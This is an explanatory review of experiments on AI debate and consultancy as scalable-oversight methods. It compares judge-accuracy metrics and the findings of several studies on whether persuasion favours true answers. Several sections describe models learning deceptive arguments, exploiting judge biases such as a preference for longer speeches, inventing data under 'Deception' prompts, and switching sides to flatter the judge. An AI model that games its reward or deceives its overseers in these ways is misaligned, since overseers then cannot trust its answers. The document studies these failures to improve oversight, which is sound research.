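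MCC only partly fills that role. In this example, the lower threshold alone would reduce it from 0.41 to 0.27. The area under the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the judge gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Under the assumptions above, the area would stay at 0.78 if only the threshold changed, but fall to 0.70 with the results in the table. Calculating it requires the judge's probabilities or repeated votes, since a single yes or no gives too little information.

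Kenton and colleagues used MCC in their 2026 experiments because it accounts for both kinds of error and depends less than accuracy does on the share of right answers. They defined reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. They also suggested that whether answer accuracy holds up may depend more on how fast MCC falls than on its level.

MCC still depends somewhat on the share of answers that are right, which training can change. In *Mind your prevalence!*, Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) constructed a case in which a classifier became worse at recognising both positive and negative cases, yet its accuracy and MCC rose because the share of positive cases had changed. A judge who accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.70 when half the answers are right and 0.56 when 90% are. The effect is smaller in the range Kenton and colleagues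 worked in, where a rise in answer accuracy from 65% to 75% would lower this judge's MCC by only about 0.02.

*Balanced accuracy* avoids the problem by averaging the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers the judge rejects. Guesné and colleagues show that it equals the accuracy the judge would have if half the answers were right. Accuracy in consultancy with assigned sides is already balanced. Balanced accuracy still depends on the judge's threshold, as the example above shows.

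### Calibration

A judge is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the answers are correct. For example, 70% of the answers it considers 70% likely to be correct are correct. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the judge's probability that an answer is correct and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. A lower score means more accurate probabilities, and a judge that always says 50% scores 0.25.

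Khan and colleagues found that human judges had lower Brier scores in debate than in consultancy. In debates where the judges asked no questions, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their answers, and 94% of those answers were correct. Human judges were underconfident in debate, while model judges were overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident even when swapping the order of the answers reversed its verdict.

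*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar difference between the protocols. People judged claims about COVID-19 before and after a debate or a consultancy with AI. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The correlation between their final judgements and the truth was 0.41 after debate and 0.20 after consultancy. Consultancy also tended to increase people's confidence whether or not they were right.

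A judge can be well calibrated without being able to tell right from wrong. In consultancy with assigned sides, a judge that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless. Probabilities still matter in training because they can serve directly as rewards, as they did for Arnesen and colleagues. If the judge's probability for the right answer falls from 95% to 55%, its verdict is still correct, but the debater defending that answer loses 40 percentage points of reward.

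### When answer accuracy matters more

If developers use debate or consultancy to label data, they rely on the judge's verdicts, so judge accuracy matters most. The relative importance of false acceptance and false rejection depends on how much harm each does. If developers can set doubtful cases aside for an expert, calibration matters too.

If developers use the protocol only for training, and users then receive the model's answer without a debate, answer accuracy matters most. Arcadia Alignment therefore chose answer accuracy as its main measure. It pointed out that answer accuracy can improve without a rise in judge accuracy, because training needs only a signal that favours correct answers on average.

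For instance, suppose that 50 of a proposer's 100 answers are right before training. The judge accepts 40 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so judge accuracy is 80%. After training, 70 answers are right, but the critic has learned to object harshly to every answer. The judge now accepts only 35 of the 70 right answers and 3 of the 30 wrong ones. Answer accuracy has risen from 50% to 70%, while judge accuracy has fallen to 62%. The judge accepts 50% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so the proposer still gets more reward by being right. Kenton and colleagues cite a training experiment on mathematics problems in which answer accuracy rose even though the critic was misleading the judge.

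A signal that is good on average can still fail under stronger optimisation. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones, but 2% of the wrong answers contain a trick that always convinces the judge. The judge's accuracy and MCC would look good at the start, but answers with the trick would be accepted more often than correct ones, so training could make the trick common. Experiments therefore need to track both kinds of accuracy as optimisation pressure increases.

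Answer accuracy has its own limitations. Kenton and colleagues checked only the final answer to each mathematics problem, so flawed reasoning that reached the right answer counted as correct. The highest accuracy reached during training can also be misleading, because developers without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and may use a later, worse version of the model.

Some studies report the *performance gap recovered*, the share of the distance between a low and a high benchmark that a method covers. Khan and colleagues reported about 60% for debate, and Kenton and colleagues reported 45%, but these figures are not comparable because they are based on different kinds of accuracy. Khan and colleagues measured judge accuracy, on a scale from a judge with no help to one who could read the whole story. Kenton and colleagues measured peak answer accuracy, which was 72.6% for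 training without a critic, 74.7% for debate training and 77.3% for training on the known answers. Debate therefore covered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between the benchmarks.

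## Does persuasion favour the true answer?

Pressure to persuade might make a judge more accurate because the truth is easier to defend. The argument has three steps:

1. A true answer usually has better evidence behind it than a false one.
2. A more skilled debater finds more of the evidence and presents it better.
3. Skill therefore helps the debater with the true answer more than the debater with the false one, so the judge picks the true answer more often as both improve.

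The third step doesn't follow from the first two. A skilled debater with a false answer also finds whatever evidence there is for it, and may get better at explaining away the evidence against it. Accuracy rises only if the true side's advantage grows with skill.

Elo ratings make the condition exact. Give a debater one rating, *E*ᴛ, for the matches in which it defends the true answer and another, *E*ꜰ, for those in which it defends the false one. When it debates a copy of itself, the ratings predict

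judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*E*ᴛ − *E*ꜰ)/400)).

A gap of 100 points gives 64% judge accuracy, and a gap of 200 gives 76%. If optimisation adds 300 points to both ratings, the debater will beat its earlier version in most matches, but the judge's accuracy will not change.

The argument doesn't depend on having an opponent, though, because a consultant arguing for the true answer can draw on the same evidence as a debater. If the argument were the whole explanation, more persuasive consultants would also make the judge more accurate.

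### The 2024 test on hidden stories

Khan and colleagues tested the argument with QuALITY questions about science fiction stories, which the judge could not see. They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous, and paired the right answer with the most tempting wrong one. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds. Each debater had up to 150 words per speech and each consultant up to 300, so the judge read at most 900 words in either format. A tool checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified. Khan and colleagues told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

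Combining four language models with two kinds of selection produced 20 debaters of different strengths. In best-of-N, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive of several draft speeches and, like a judge, couldn't see the story. In critique-and-refinement, a model wrote several critiques of a draft, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the debater revised its speech. Each debater played four matches against different opponents on 291 questions, covering both sides of each question, and the results were used to calculate the Elo ratings.

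All the debaters had higher Elo ratings when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, and the gap widened as their overall rating rose. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. Judge accuracy rose with the debater's overall rating, and this couldn't be an accident of the questions used to produce the ratings. The trend also held when the judge was a different model from the one that had selected the speeches.

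In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as consultants won more often. The results for the strongest experts, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, were as follows:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The human judges saw experts of only this one strength. They did better with debate than with consultancy, but the evidence that judges become more accurate as debaters improve comes only from the AI judges.

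The result also rests largely on differences between models. The underlying model predicted a debater's persuasiveness better than the kind or amount of selection did, and a stronger model both understands the story and argues better. When the comparison was limited to Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo with different values of N, judge accuracy still rose with the debaters' win rate and fell with the consultants'. But the optimisation pressure was mild, and GPT-4-Turbo's skill levelled off beyond best-of-16, perhaps because the runs with N = 32 used a higher sampling temperature.

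The experimenters also set strict word limits to stop debaters from winning just by making longer speeches. In early trials, GPT-4-Turbo had favoured longer speeches even when they were worse, and debaters with higher word limits had received higher ratings. A developer who didn't know about such a bias would have left debaters free to exploit it.

### Where the true side's advantage comes from

The choice of questions almost guaranteed that the first step of the argument would hold, because if every careful reader of a story agrees on the answer, the story must contain good evidence for it. Many questions that developers would want to settle by debate are less clear-cut.

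Khan and colleagues also varied what the experts could show the judge. Judges were much more accurate when experts could use only quotations than when they could add arguments of their own, and less accurate when experts could use only arguments. Both effects appeared in debate and in consultancy. In this setting, the true side's advantage came from the verified text, and freedom to argue helped the false side. Without the quotation tool, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a version of the story that supported it, and the judge would have no way to check.

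This suggests a narrower version of the first explanation, in which pressure to persuade may help the judge when evidence the judge can verify is more persuasive than anything else. If fluency or an invented detail persuades just as well, there is no reason to expect skill at persuasion to favour the true answer.

Some results support the second step, that more skilled debaters find and use more evidence. Best-of-N and critique-and-refinement both increased the number of verified quotations in a debater's speeches. Stronger debaters also preferred longer quotations and made up quotations less often. These counts combine both sides of each debate, so they don't show that the debater with the right answer gained more. The mistakes human judges made are better evidence for that. In debate, the most common cause was a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater had picked poor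 quotations and missed evidence that a better debater could have used.

More time to argue did not have the same effect as more skill. AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate, and weaker judges got markedly worse after that. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as the rounds go on. In consultancy, extra rounds in which the judge asked questions made consultants arguing for the wrong answer less persuasive. If longer debates mainly helped judges find the true answer, accuracy should have risen with more rounds.

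These are all *free-form* debates, where the judge reads a whole exchange in ordinary prose. The 2018 proposal was stricter, since the debate would narrow to one point and the judge would only have to check that. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the free-form version in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Michael and colleagues had already raised one possible limit: on some questions, the best strategy for both sides may be to make an argument too complex for the judge to follow, which would end in stalemate.

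### Why stronger consultants made the judge less accurate

Khan and colleagues found that selecting among drafts helped consultants with wrong answers more than consultants with right ones. They suggest that the models' earlier training explains this. Developers had trained the models to be honest and helpful, so they already argued well for right answers, but they argued badly for wrong ones and often conceded. Selection therefore had little room to improve the arguments for right answers, while for wrong answers it could pick out the occasional draft that tried something deceptive.

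Part of this pattern would appear however honest the models were, because win rates cannot exceed 100%. A consultant that wins 95% of the time when arguing for the right answer can gain at most five percentage points, while one that wins 60% of the time when arguing for the wrong answer can gain up to 40. Win rates will therefore rise more for wrong answers even if selection improves the arguments on both sides equally.

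The explanation also doesn't account for the main difference between debate and consultancy. The debaters were the same models as the consultants, with the same earlier training, and selection gave them the same chance to try deceptive arguments. Yet in debate, the right side gained more than the wrong side. Either having an opponent changed what selection rewarded, or the judge responded differently to the two protocols.

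The fall in accuracy was probably due in part to the AI judge believing consultants too readily, and may reflect this more than any link between persuasion and truth. The judge sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, although half of them were defending wrong answers, and this alone kept its accuracy below 60%.

The reported figures allow a rough estimate of credulity's effect. If the consultant won exactly 90% of the time and the judge was right 54% of the time, the judge believed the consultant about 94% of the time when the consultant was right and 86% when the consultant was wrong. Under the same normal-distribution assumption as before, the best possible threshold would raise accuracy to about 59%. If the consultant won 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 69%. Both are below the 76% for debate. Credulity therefore seems to explain some of the gap, but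 its share is uncertain because the range is wide and choosing between two rival cases is easier than ruling on one.

The human judges were right 78% of the time when they heard equally strong consultants, which also suggests that the collapse was partly specific to the AI judge. When Arnesen and colleagues used training instead of selection and calibrated the judge first, accuracy rose with the debaters' skill but showed no trend with the consultants' skill. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise in debate than for the fall in consultancy.

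Khan and colleagues also found that taking a majority vote over several verdicts by the same AI judge raised its accuracy by four percentage points in debate and slightly lowered it in consultancy. Voting removes random mistakes but leaves systematic ones. It helped in debate because the judge tended towards the right answer, but in consultancy the judge tended to agree with the consultant, which voting does not correct.

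### Nine tasks instead of one

Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three *extractive* tasks, as in QuALITY, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In five *closed* tasks, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so any disadvantage came from being a weaker model. The ninth task combined text and images. The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

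With assigned sides, judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy on every kind of task. Debate's advantage over a judge answering alone was less consistent. It improved accuracy on extractive tasks for every judge except Gemma 7B. On closed tasks, it helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so it had little to learn from them, and half of what it read argued for the wrong answer.

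In the first of two tests of optimisation pressure, Kenton and colleagues compared debaters that gave their first draft with debaters that chose the best of four. The selected speeches earned higher Elo ratings, but judge accuracy did not rise significantly. They considered this a mildly bad sign, since best-of-N selection is meant to stand in for training. Unlike in Khan and colleagues' study, however, the debater model chose among its own drafts, so selection favoured what Gemini 1.5 Pro rated as persuasive and did not directly favour what a weaker judge would approve.

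They also compared five debaters of different strengths: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without best-of-4. All five were more persuasive when defending the right answer. On extractive tasks this advantage grew slightly with the debater's overall rating, and judge accuracy rose too. On closed tasks the advantage showed no clear trend, and ratings and judge accuracy varied little between debaters.

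Kenton and colleagues think the judge depends more on debaters who control its access to the facts. This fits the narrower explanation based on verifiable evidence. If the judge can't see the article, a better debater can supply a decisive passage. On a logic problem, the judge already has every premise but lacks the ability to reason from them, and a more polished speech may not provide that ability.

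Two limitations make the weaker trend less informative. The ratings came from opening statements alone, so debaters could not expose each other's mistakes. The Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities would suggest, possibly because they preferred the style of their own model family. Separately, Kenton and colleagues did not vary the consultants' strength, so their experiments did not test whether accuracy falls as consultants improve.

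### When models choose their side

In Kenton and colleagues' open protocols, where models defend the answers they favour, judges sided with the model's choice less often in debate than in consultancy. In debate, they were much more likely to reject a wrong choice but also somewhat less likely to accept a right one. On extractive tasks, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both protocols, while weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

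Debate's net effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is right. On extractive tasks the open consultant was right 88% of the time, so for every percentage point of accuracy that debate loses on right answers, it must gain more than seven on wrong ones to keep overall accuracy the same. On questions with images, where the consultant was right 71% of the time, it must gain about two and a half. A judge's scepticism adds less to overall accuracy when the model makes few mistakes, even though those mistakes may be the ones that matter most in training.

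Open debate is also a harder test of the truth advantage. When the model chooses the wrong answer, a copy of the same model has to defend the right one, and it may not recognise the best evidence for it. The judge still caught many more errors than in consultancy, which suggests that the true answer can keep some advantage even when neither debater would have chosen it.

### Later tests with stronger debaters

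*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) followed Kenton and colleagues' setup and varied the capability of both debaters and judges on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The judge's score rose with its own capability, while the debaters' score stayed level as they became more capable. More capable debaters made the judge neither less nor more accurate. As in the closed tasks, the debaters had no article that was hidden from the judge.

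Elasky and Nakasako compared a single draft with best-of-4 on programming problems and visual puzzles. GPT-5-mini debated with GPT-5-nano as the judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as the judge. The proposer chose its own answer. Debate did not meaningfully improve the judge's accuracy over a matched consultancy in either model family.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct new test of persuasion as an objective. It evolved the debater's instructions and left its weights unchanged. The process began with 35 short prompts in seven families, including Rationality, Authority, Emotional Appeal and Deception. They included a Rationality prompt to use statistics and a Deception prompt to invent data. In each of 20 generations, the prompts competed in debates about hidden QuALITY stories. The half with the lowest Elo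 ratings in each family dropped out, and a language model wrote variations on the rest.

The evolved prompts were more persuasive than a similar number of prompts written without selection. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model and ten questions, a prompt's Elo rating was strongly correlated with judge accuracy on new questions (*r* = 0.892). This correlation seems to confirm the 2024 trend with a different kind of optimisation.

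The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers all seven families, including Inept Persuasion, which consisted of deliberately bad strategies such as incoherent arguments. Selection was reversed for this family, so its strategies kept getting worse. A group of debaters with low ratings and low accuracy would produce a strong correlation even if the skilled debaters showed no trend among themselves. The test was also very small, with only ten questions.

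The changes over time are more worrying. In a run with 100 questions, Rationality prompts improved fastest and led for most of it, but Deception prompts overtook them in the last two generations. Honest arguments may be easier to find, and deceptive ones may catch up once selection has refined them. Two generations of one run can't establish this, but a short experiment would miss such a reversal. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone because it can reward deceptive strategies.

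The study also compared persuasion with a truth objective, in which two prompts worked as a team and scored when the judge chose the correct answer. In ten of twelve conditions, accuracy fell less between training questions and new ones for prompts evolved for persuasion than for truth-optimised prompts, with a difference of up to 13.94 percentage points. In many conditions, the persuasion prompts matched or exceeded the truth-optimised prompts on new questions, probably because truth optimisation overfitted, especially when it had only three or five training questions. With 100 questions and a 32-billion-parameter model, the truth objective did slightly better.

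The experiments that varied debater strength therefore differ a good deal in what they changed.

| Experiments | What made debaters stronger | Was evidence hidden from the judge? | Judge accuracy in debate | Did consultants' strength vary too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Different models, best-of-N, critique-and-refinement | Yes | Rose | Yes; accuracy fell |
| Kenton and colleagues, extractive tasks | Mainly different models | Yes | Rose slightly | No |
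| Kenton and colleagues, closed tasks | Mainly different models | No | No clear trend | No |
| Reedi and colleagues | Evolved prompts | Yes | Higher for more persuasive prompts | No |

All the clear increases come from tasks with text hidden from the judge, where a better debater can most easily supply missing evidence.

### Arguing against one's own beliefs

The experiments so far equate lying with defending a wrong answer. But a debater may sincerely favour the wrong answer, and then any difficulty it has with lying won't make it less persuasive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, separated belief from truth by using moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They did not vary optimisation pressure, and without correct answers they could not measure judge accuracy.

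Four models answered each question five times, then answered a rephrased version. All the models were consistent on 145 questions, and they debated both sides of these with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Every model had a higher Elo rating when defending the position it had favoured. Consultants also won more often when they argued for what they believed.

Carro and colleagues interpret this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. Language models learn from similar data, and this judge tended to choose the same position on a question whichever debater argued for it, with agreement averaging 84.5% in simultaneous debates. If the judge and the debaters lean the same way, a debater will win more often when it argues for its own view, even if its arguments are no better.

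In a separate comparison, GPT-5-chat rated arguments that the same model had written for and against that model's own view, without being told which were which. It rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence. So the models wrote better arguments for positions they rejected, but won less often with them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a debater's honesty makes its arguments better.

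When Carro and colleagues let models choose a side and described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the models' own, the models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour. They rarely switched without a description. Under pressure to win, a debater that can choose its side might therefore learn to argue for what the judge already believes, which would help accuracy only where the judge is already right.

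### Judges with opinions of their own

A judge who cannot read the story under debate starts with almost no opinion about the answer. Two later sets of experiments tested people and models on questions where they did have opinions. Both compared debate with consultancy at a single level of debater strength, so they show whether the true answer has an advantage but not whether optimisation pressure increases that advantage.

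*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* split its human judges by their views on COVID-19. GPT-4o provided the arguments and cited sources. Among the 34 judges with mainstream views, accuracy was 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. This group had started at 63.4%, so consultancy lowered its accuracy. Among the 34 sceptics, accuracy was 69.0% after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, a difference that was not statistically significant.

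In the same data, consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the true answer, even with nobody arguing against them. Consultants arguing for the right answer changed the minds of 74.7% of judges who were initially wrong, while those arguing for the wrong answer changed the minds of 50.7% of judges who were initially right. The comparison is imperfect because judges may have been less sure of the claims they got wrong.

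On these claims, AI judges without a persona were right 69.8% of the time after debate, about the same as people. Those given a description of a particular person's background and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

The advantage for AI judges did not appear in the newest experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used 100 pairs of claims about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. No text was hidden, so the debaters' only advantage was knowing more or reasoning better.

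People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Another group's accuracy did not change significantly after consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because the debate group had started lower, the two groups ended only about nine points apart, despite the debate group's sixteen-point improvement. The result still shows people correcting false beliefs without the verified quotations that helped the true side in QuALITY.

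Most of the AI judges didn't improve. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% after debate, which just missed statistical significance, and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate. The stronger judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than people did. That can't explain why some of them lost accuracy, or why the much weaker Gemma lost the most.

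In another condition, Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold a true or false general belief about the topic. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when the belief was true (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate when it was false (13.1% to 8.1%). Arguments on both sides seemed to strengthen whatever view it began with. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when it began with the false belief. These instructed beliefs are hard to compare with human ones, since a model told to hold a view may just be following instructions.

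When judges discuss a debate with each other, an argument's success may depend little on its truth. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. The true answer had the advantage in panels that mixed different models, where judges in a correct minority gave it up 11.1% of the time and judges in an incorrect minority switched to it 27.8% of the time.

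## What the judge gains from seeing both sides

If debaters and consultants are equally skilled, skill alone can't explain why judges are more accurate in debate. Another explanation is that a debate judge hears a case for each answer. A weak case is easier to recognise next to a strong one, even if the debaters never reply to each other.

Comparison also changes how optimisation affects the judge. Suppose a speech impresses the judge by an amount *e* + *b*, where *e* reflects the evidence and *b* is a boost from confident wording or other devices that work equally well for both answers. A consultancy judge believes the speaker if *e* + *b* passes some threshold. If training raises *b*, more consultants pass, including more of those defending wrong answers. A debate judge compares *e*₁ + *b* with *e*₂ + *b*, so *b* cancels out. In this simple model, raising *b* can severely reduce the accuracy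 of a consultancy judge who doesn't adjust the threshold, but it doesn't affect a debate judge. The debate judge's accuracy improves only if training adds more evidence to speeches for right answers than to speeches for wrong ones.

### Evidence, comparison and refutation

An opponent could help the judge in three ways. In the debate about Pashkov, the second debater presented new evidence, the invoice in the stolen car. The judge could then weigh it against the remark about disturbances near the United States. The debaters could also rebut each other, which Irving and colleagues considered a key reason debate might work.

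Arnesen and colleagues measured these contributions separately by comparing debate with three forms of consultancy. In *single consultancy*, a consultant gives two speeches for an assigned answer and the judge states a probability. *Ensembled consultancy* combines two single consultancies on the same question, one for each answer. The judge reads them separately and the experimenters average the results. If the judge gives the right answer a probability *p* after hearing its consultant, and gives the wrong answer a probability *q* after hearing the other consultant, the average for the right answer is

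½ × [*p* + (1 − *q*)],

which is above 50% whenever *p* is greater than *q*. A gullible judge with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.7 believes both consultants, and so gets one of the two single consultancies wrong. The ensembled verdict is still right.

*Double consultancy* puts both consultants' speeches in one transcript so the judge can compare them. The consultants never see each other's speeches, whereas in debate each speaker reads the opponent's opening before writing a second speech.

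### Training the judge and the speakers

Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, but it was overconfident and agreed with untrained consultants 72% of the time. To correct both faults, they fine-tuned it on human verdicts from earlier experiments, covering 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts. About a tenth of those verdicts were wrong, but they were included because the aim was to imitate human judges. The judge then stayed fixed, and it never trained on speeches from the models it would assess.

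The debaters and consultants were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate speeches by human experts and GPT-4 models, then were trained with a modified form of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from preferences between pairs of outputs.

To produce the pairs, a debater played against a copy of itself and wrote two versions of each speech. The debate continued separately from each version, so two turns yielded three pairs of speeches and four complete transcripts. The reward *r* for a speech was the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer, averaged over the transcripts containing the speech, and was calculated without using the correct answer.

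Standard DPO records only which of two speeches did better. The modified version also used the size of the difference, and trained the model towards preferring speech 0 to speech 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(*r*₀ − *r*₁))).

At γ = 7, the value used for debate, speeches worth 0.80 and 0.60 give a target of 80%. Speeches worth 0.61 and 0.60 give 52%, so a trivial difference has little influence. Each of the two training rounds added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions.

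Arnesen and colleagues then tested checkpoints, versions of the models saved at different points in training, on 433 hard QuALITY questions about stories that the judge couldn't see. The debater's win rate against other checkpoints rose from 31% to 67% over training. In self-play, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the one trained only by imitation (*p* < 10⁻⁶). In consultancy, the judge sided with the first checkpoint 36% of the time and with the last one 50% or 52% of the time (the paper gives both figures), but judge accuracy showed no trend.

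### How much each part contributes

The table shows judge accuracy across all checkpoints. A question counts as easier if, before preference training, the debater picked the right answer when asked which side to defend. It did so on 66% of questions.

| Protocol | What it adds to the row above | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | – | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
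| Ensembled consultancy | Evidence for both answers | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Direct comparison | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Replies to the opponent, and training as a debater | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Seven points of debate's nine-point advantage over single consultancy appear before either side can reply to the other. This is the best evidence that the advantage in this experiment came mostly from the judge hearing both sides.

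Some of the gain would come from hearing two speakers instead of one. Under the same normal-distribution assumption as before, a judge with a neutral threshold who is right in 68% of single consultancies would be right about 75% of the time after combining two independent impressions. Double consultancy reaches that level but ensembled consultancy doesn't, possibly because the two impressions aren't independent. If the wrong answer sounds plausible from the question alone, the judge will tend to believe the consultant defending it and doubt the other one. Averaging can't correct an error that both verdicts share, but a judge who sees both sets of quotations together may rely less on how plausible the answer first sounded.

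The last two points are harder to interpret because debaters can answer each other and have also trained for a different reward. Arnesen and colleagues trained all their two-turn consultants to win single consultancies and used the ensembled and double forms only for testing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of replies from the effect of training. A two-point gap on 433 questions is also small enough that another set of questions might change it.

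### Whether rebuttals matter

In a further experiment, Arnesen and colleagues removed the replies by training separate models to give a single speech each, written without seeing the opponent's. The judge was as accurate in these one-turn debates as in two-turn debates, which suggests that refutation is not an important part of debate's advantage.

The one-turn experiment also partly fills the gap in the training comparison. In both one-turn debate and one-turn double consultancy, the judge reads two speeches, one for each answer, and neither responds to the other. The only difference is that the debater's reward in training came from a judge who had read both speeches, while the consultant's came from a judge who had read one. The one-turn debater is therefore, in effect, a model trained under double consultancy.

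Judges were equally accurate with the debate and consultancy models at the start. In the second half of training, every debate checkpoint led to more accurate verdicts than every consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the final consultancy checkpoint. Letting the judge compare speeches during training seems to have made the speeches more useful, even without rebuttals.

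Refutation might still be useful for better debaters. In one transcript, the question is whether a family is travelling to colonise planets or to make money. Both debaters begin their second speeches by accusing the other of misinterpreting a quotation. A judge who can't read the story has little basis for deciding which accusation is fair. Rebuttals from a stronger model might supply the missing context.

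The results by difficulty also allow for some benefit from refutation. Debate beat double consultancy by 0.3 points on the easier questions and by 3.7 on the harder ones. But the harder group has only about 150 questions, and the difference could again come from training rather than from the debaters' replies to each other.

### What the models learned to do

Double consultancy, which also shows the judge both sides, came close to debate in average accuracy, but its accuracy showed no upward trend as the consultants became more persuasive. Accuracy clearly rose with skill only for models that had trained as debaters. Seeing both sides therefore explains most of debate's higher accuracy at a given level of skill, but not why accuracy improves under optimisation pressure.

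The improvement seems to have come from debaters presenting more evidence. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before preference training. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this fall is barely significant because the results varied so much. The consultant also became repetitive. In the final version's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first. In terms of the simple model above, debate training seems to have increased the evidence *e*, while consultancy training mainly increased the boost *b*.

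Extra quotations can help the judge even when neither debater refutes the other, because they reveal more of the hidden story. But a count of quoted words doesn't show that the quotations were relevant, or that the debater with the right answer found better ones.

To see whether the models' methods would work on another judge, Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same models without any special training. Debaters that won more often with the original judge also won more often with GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to please the original judge. However, the consultants' win rates also covered a much narrower range, which tends to weaken a correlation.

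Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent makes such tricks less rewarding during training. This effect is separate from the help a judge gets when reaching a verdict. The two training runs also used different settings, which could explain some of the difference in behaviour. After searching for settings that worked well, they used γ = 10 for consultancy and a different learning rate in the second round of debate training.

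### An earlier training run without the gain

Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) earlier reported on training debaters with reinforcement learning, also on hidden QuALITY stories. The debaters began as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. Each gave one speech without seeing the opponent's, because earlier models had struggled to engage with what an opponent said. The reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred the debater's answer to the other one.

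Training raised the debaters' Elo ratings, and best-of-N selection raised them further, but judge accuracy showed no strong relationship with the ratings. The judge saw both sides throughout, so this is another sign that doing so doesn't guarantee better accuracy as debaters get stronger.

The difference between Radhakrishnan's result and that of Arnesen and colleagues is more likely due to what the models learned than to the format, since Arnesen and colleagues' one-turn debaters did improve the judge's accuracy. Radhakrishnan's debaters quoted roughly the same amount throughout training, whereas the amount nearly doubled in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment. If debaters become more persuasive without revealing more of the story, the judge has little new evidence to compare. Radhakrishnan thought the likely cause was the limited ability of the models at the time. That may be part of it,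 but Arnesen and colleagues found that accuracy rose with debaters of only 8 billion parameters, though they used a different judge.

Across debaters of all strengths, 50 steps of training on correct answers raised the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that trained on the same questions but never saw the speeches stayed at about 67%. The speeches therefore added about six points to the untrained judge's accuracy and almost eleven to the trained judge's, which suggests that a judge may need practice to make full use of both sides.

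### When the judge can see everything

Seeing evidence from both sides should matter less if the judge can look for evidence independently. Arnesen and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Parrish and others in which debates of one or two rounds didn't help people answer QuALITY questions. Those judges had a short time to read the story, so they needed quotations less than a judge who sees none of it. However, the debates were also shorter than in the later human experiments.

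Open tasks raise another difficulty because both answers may be wrong, and comparing two answers helps most when one is right. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researchers have done little work on which verdict would improve the model when both are wrong. Having a proposer and a critic avoids this problem because the judge rules on only one answer, which the critic argues against.

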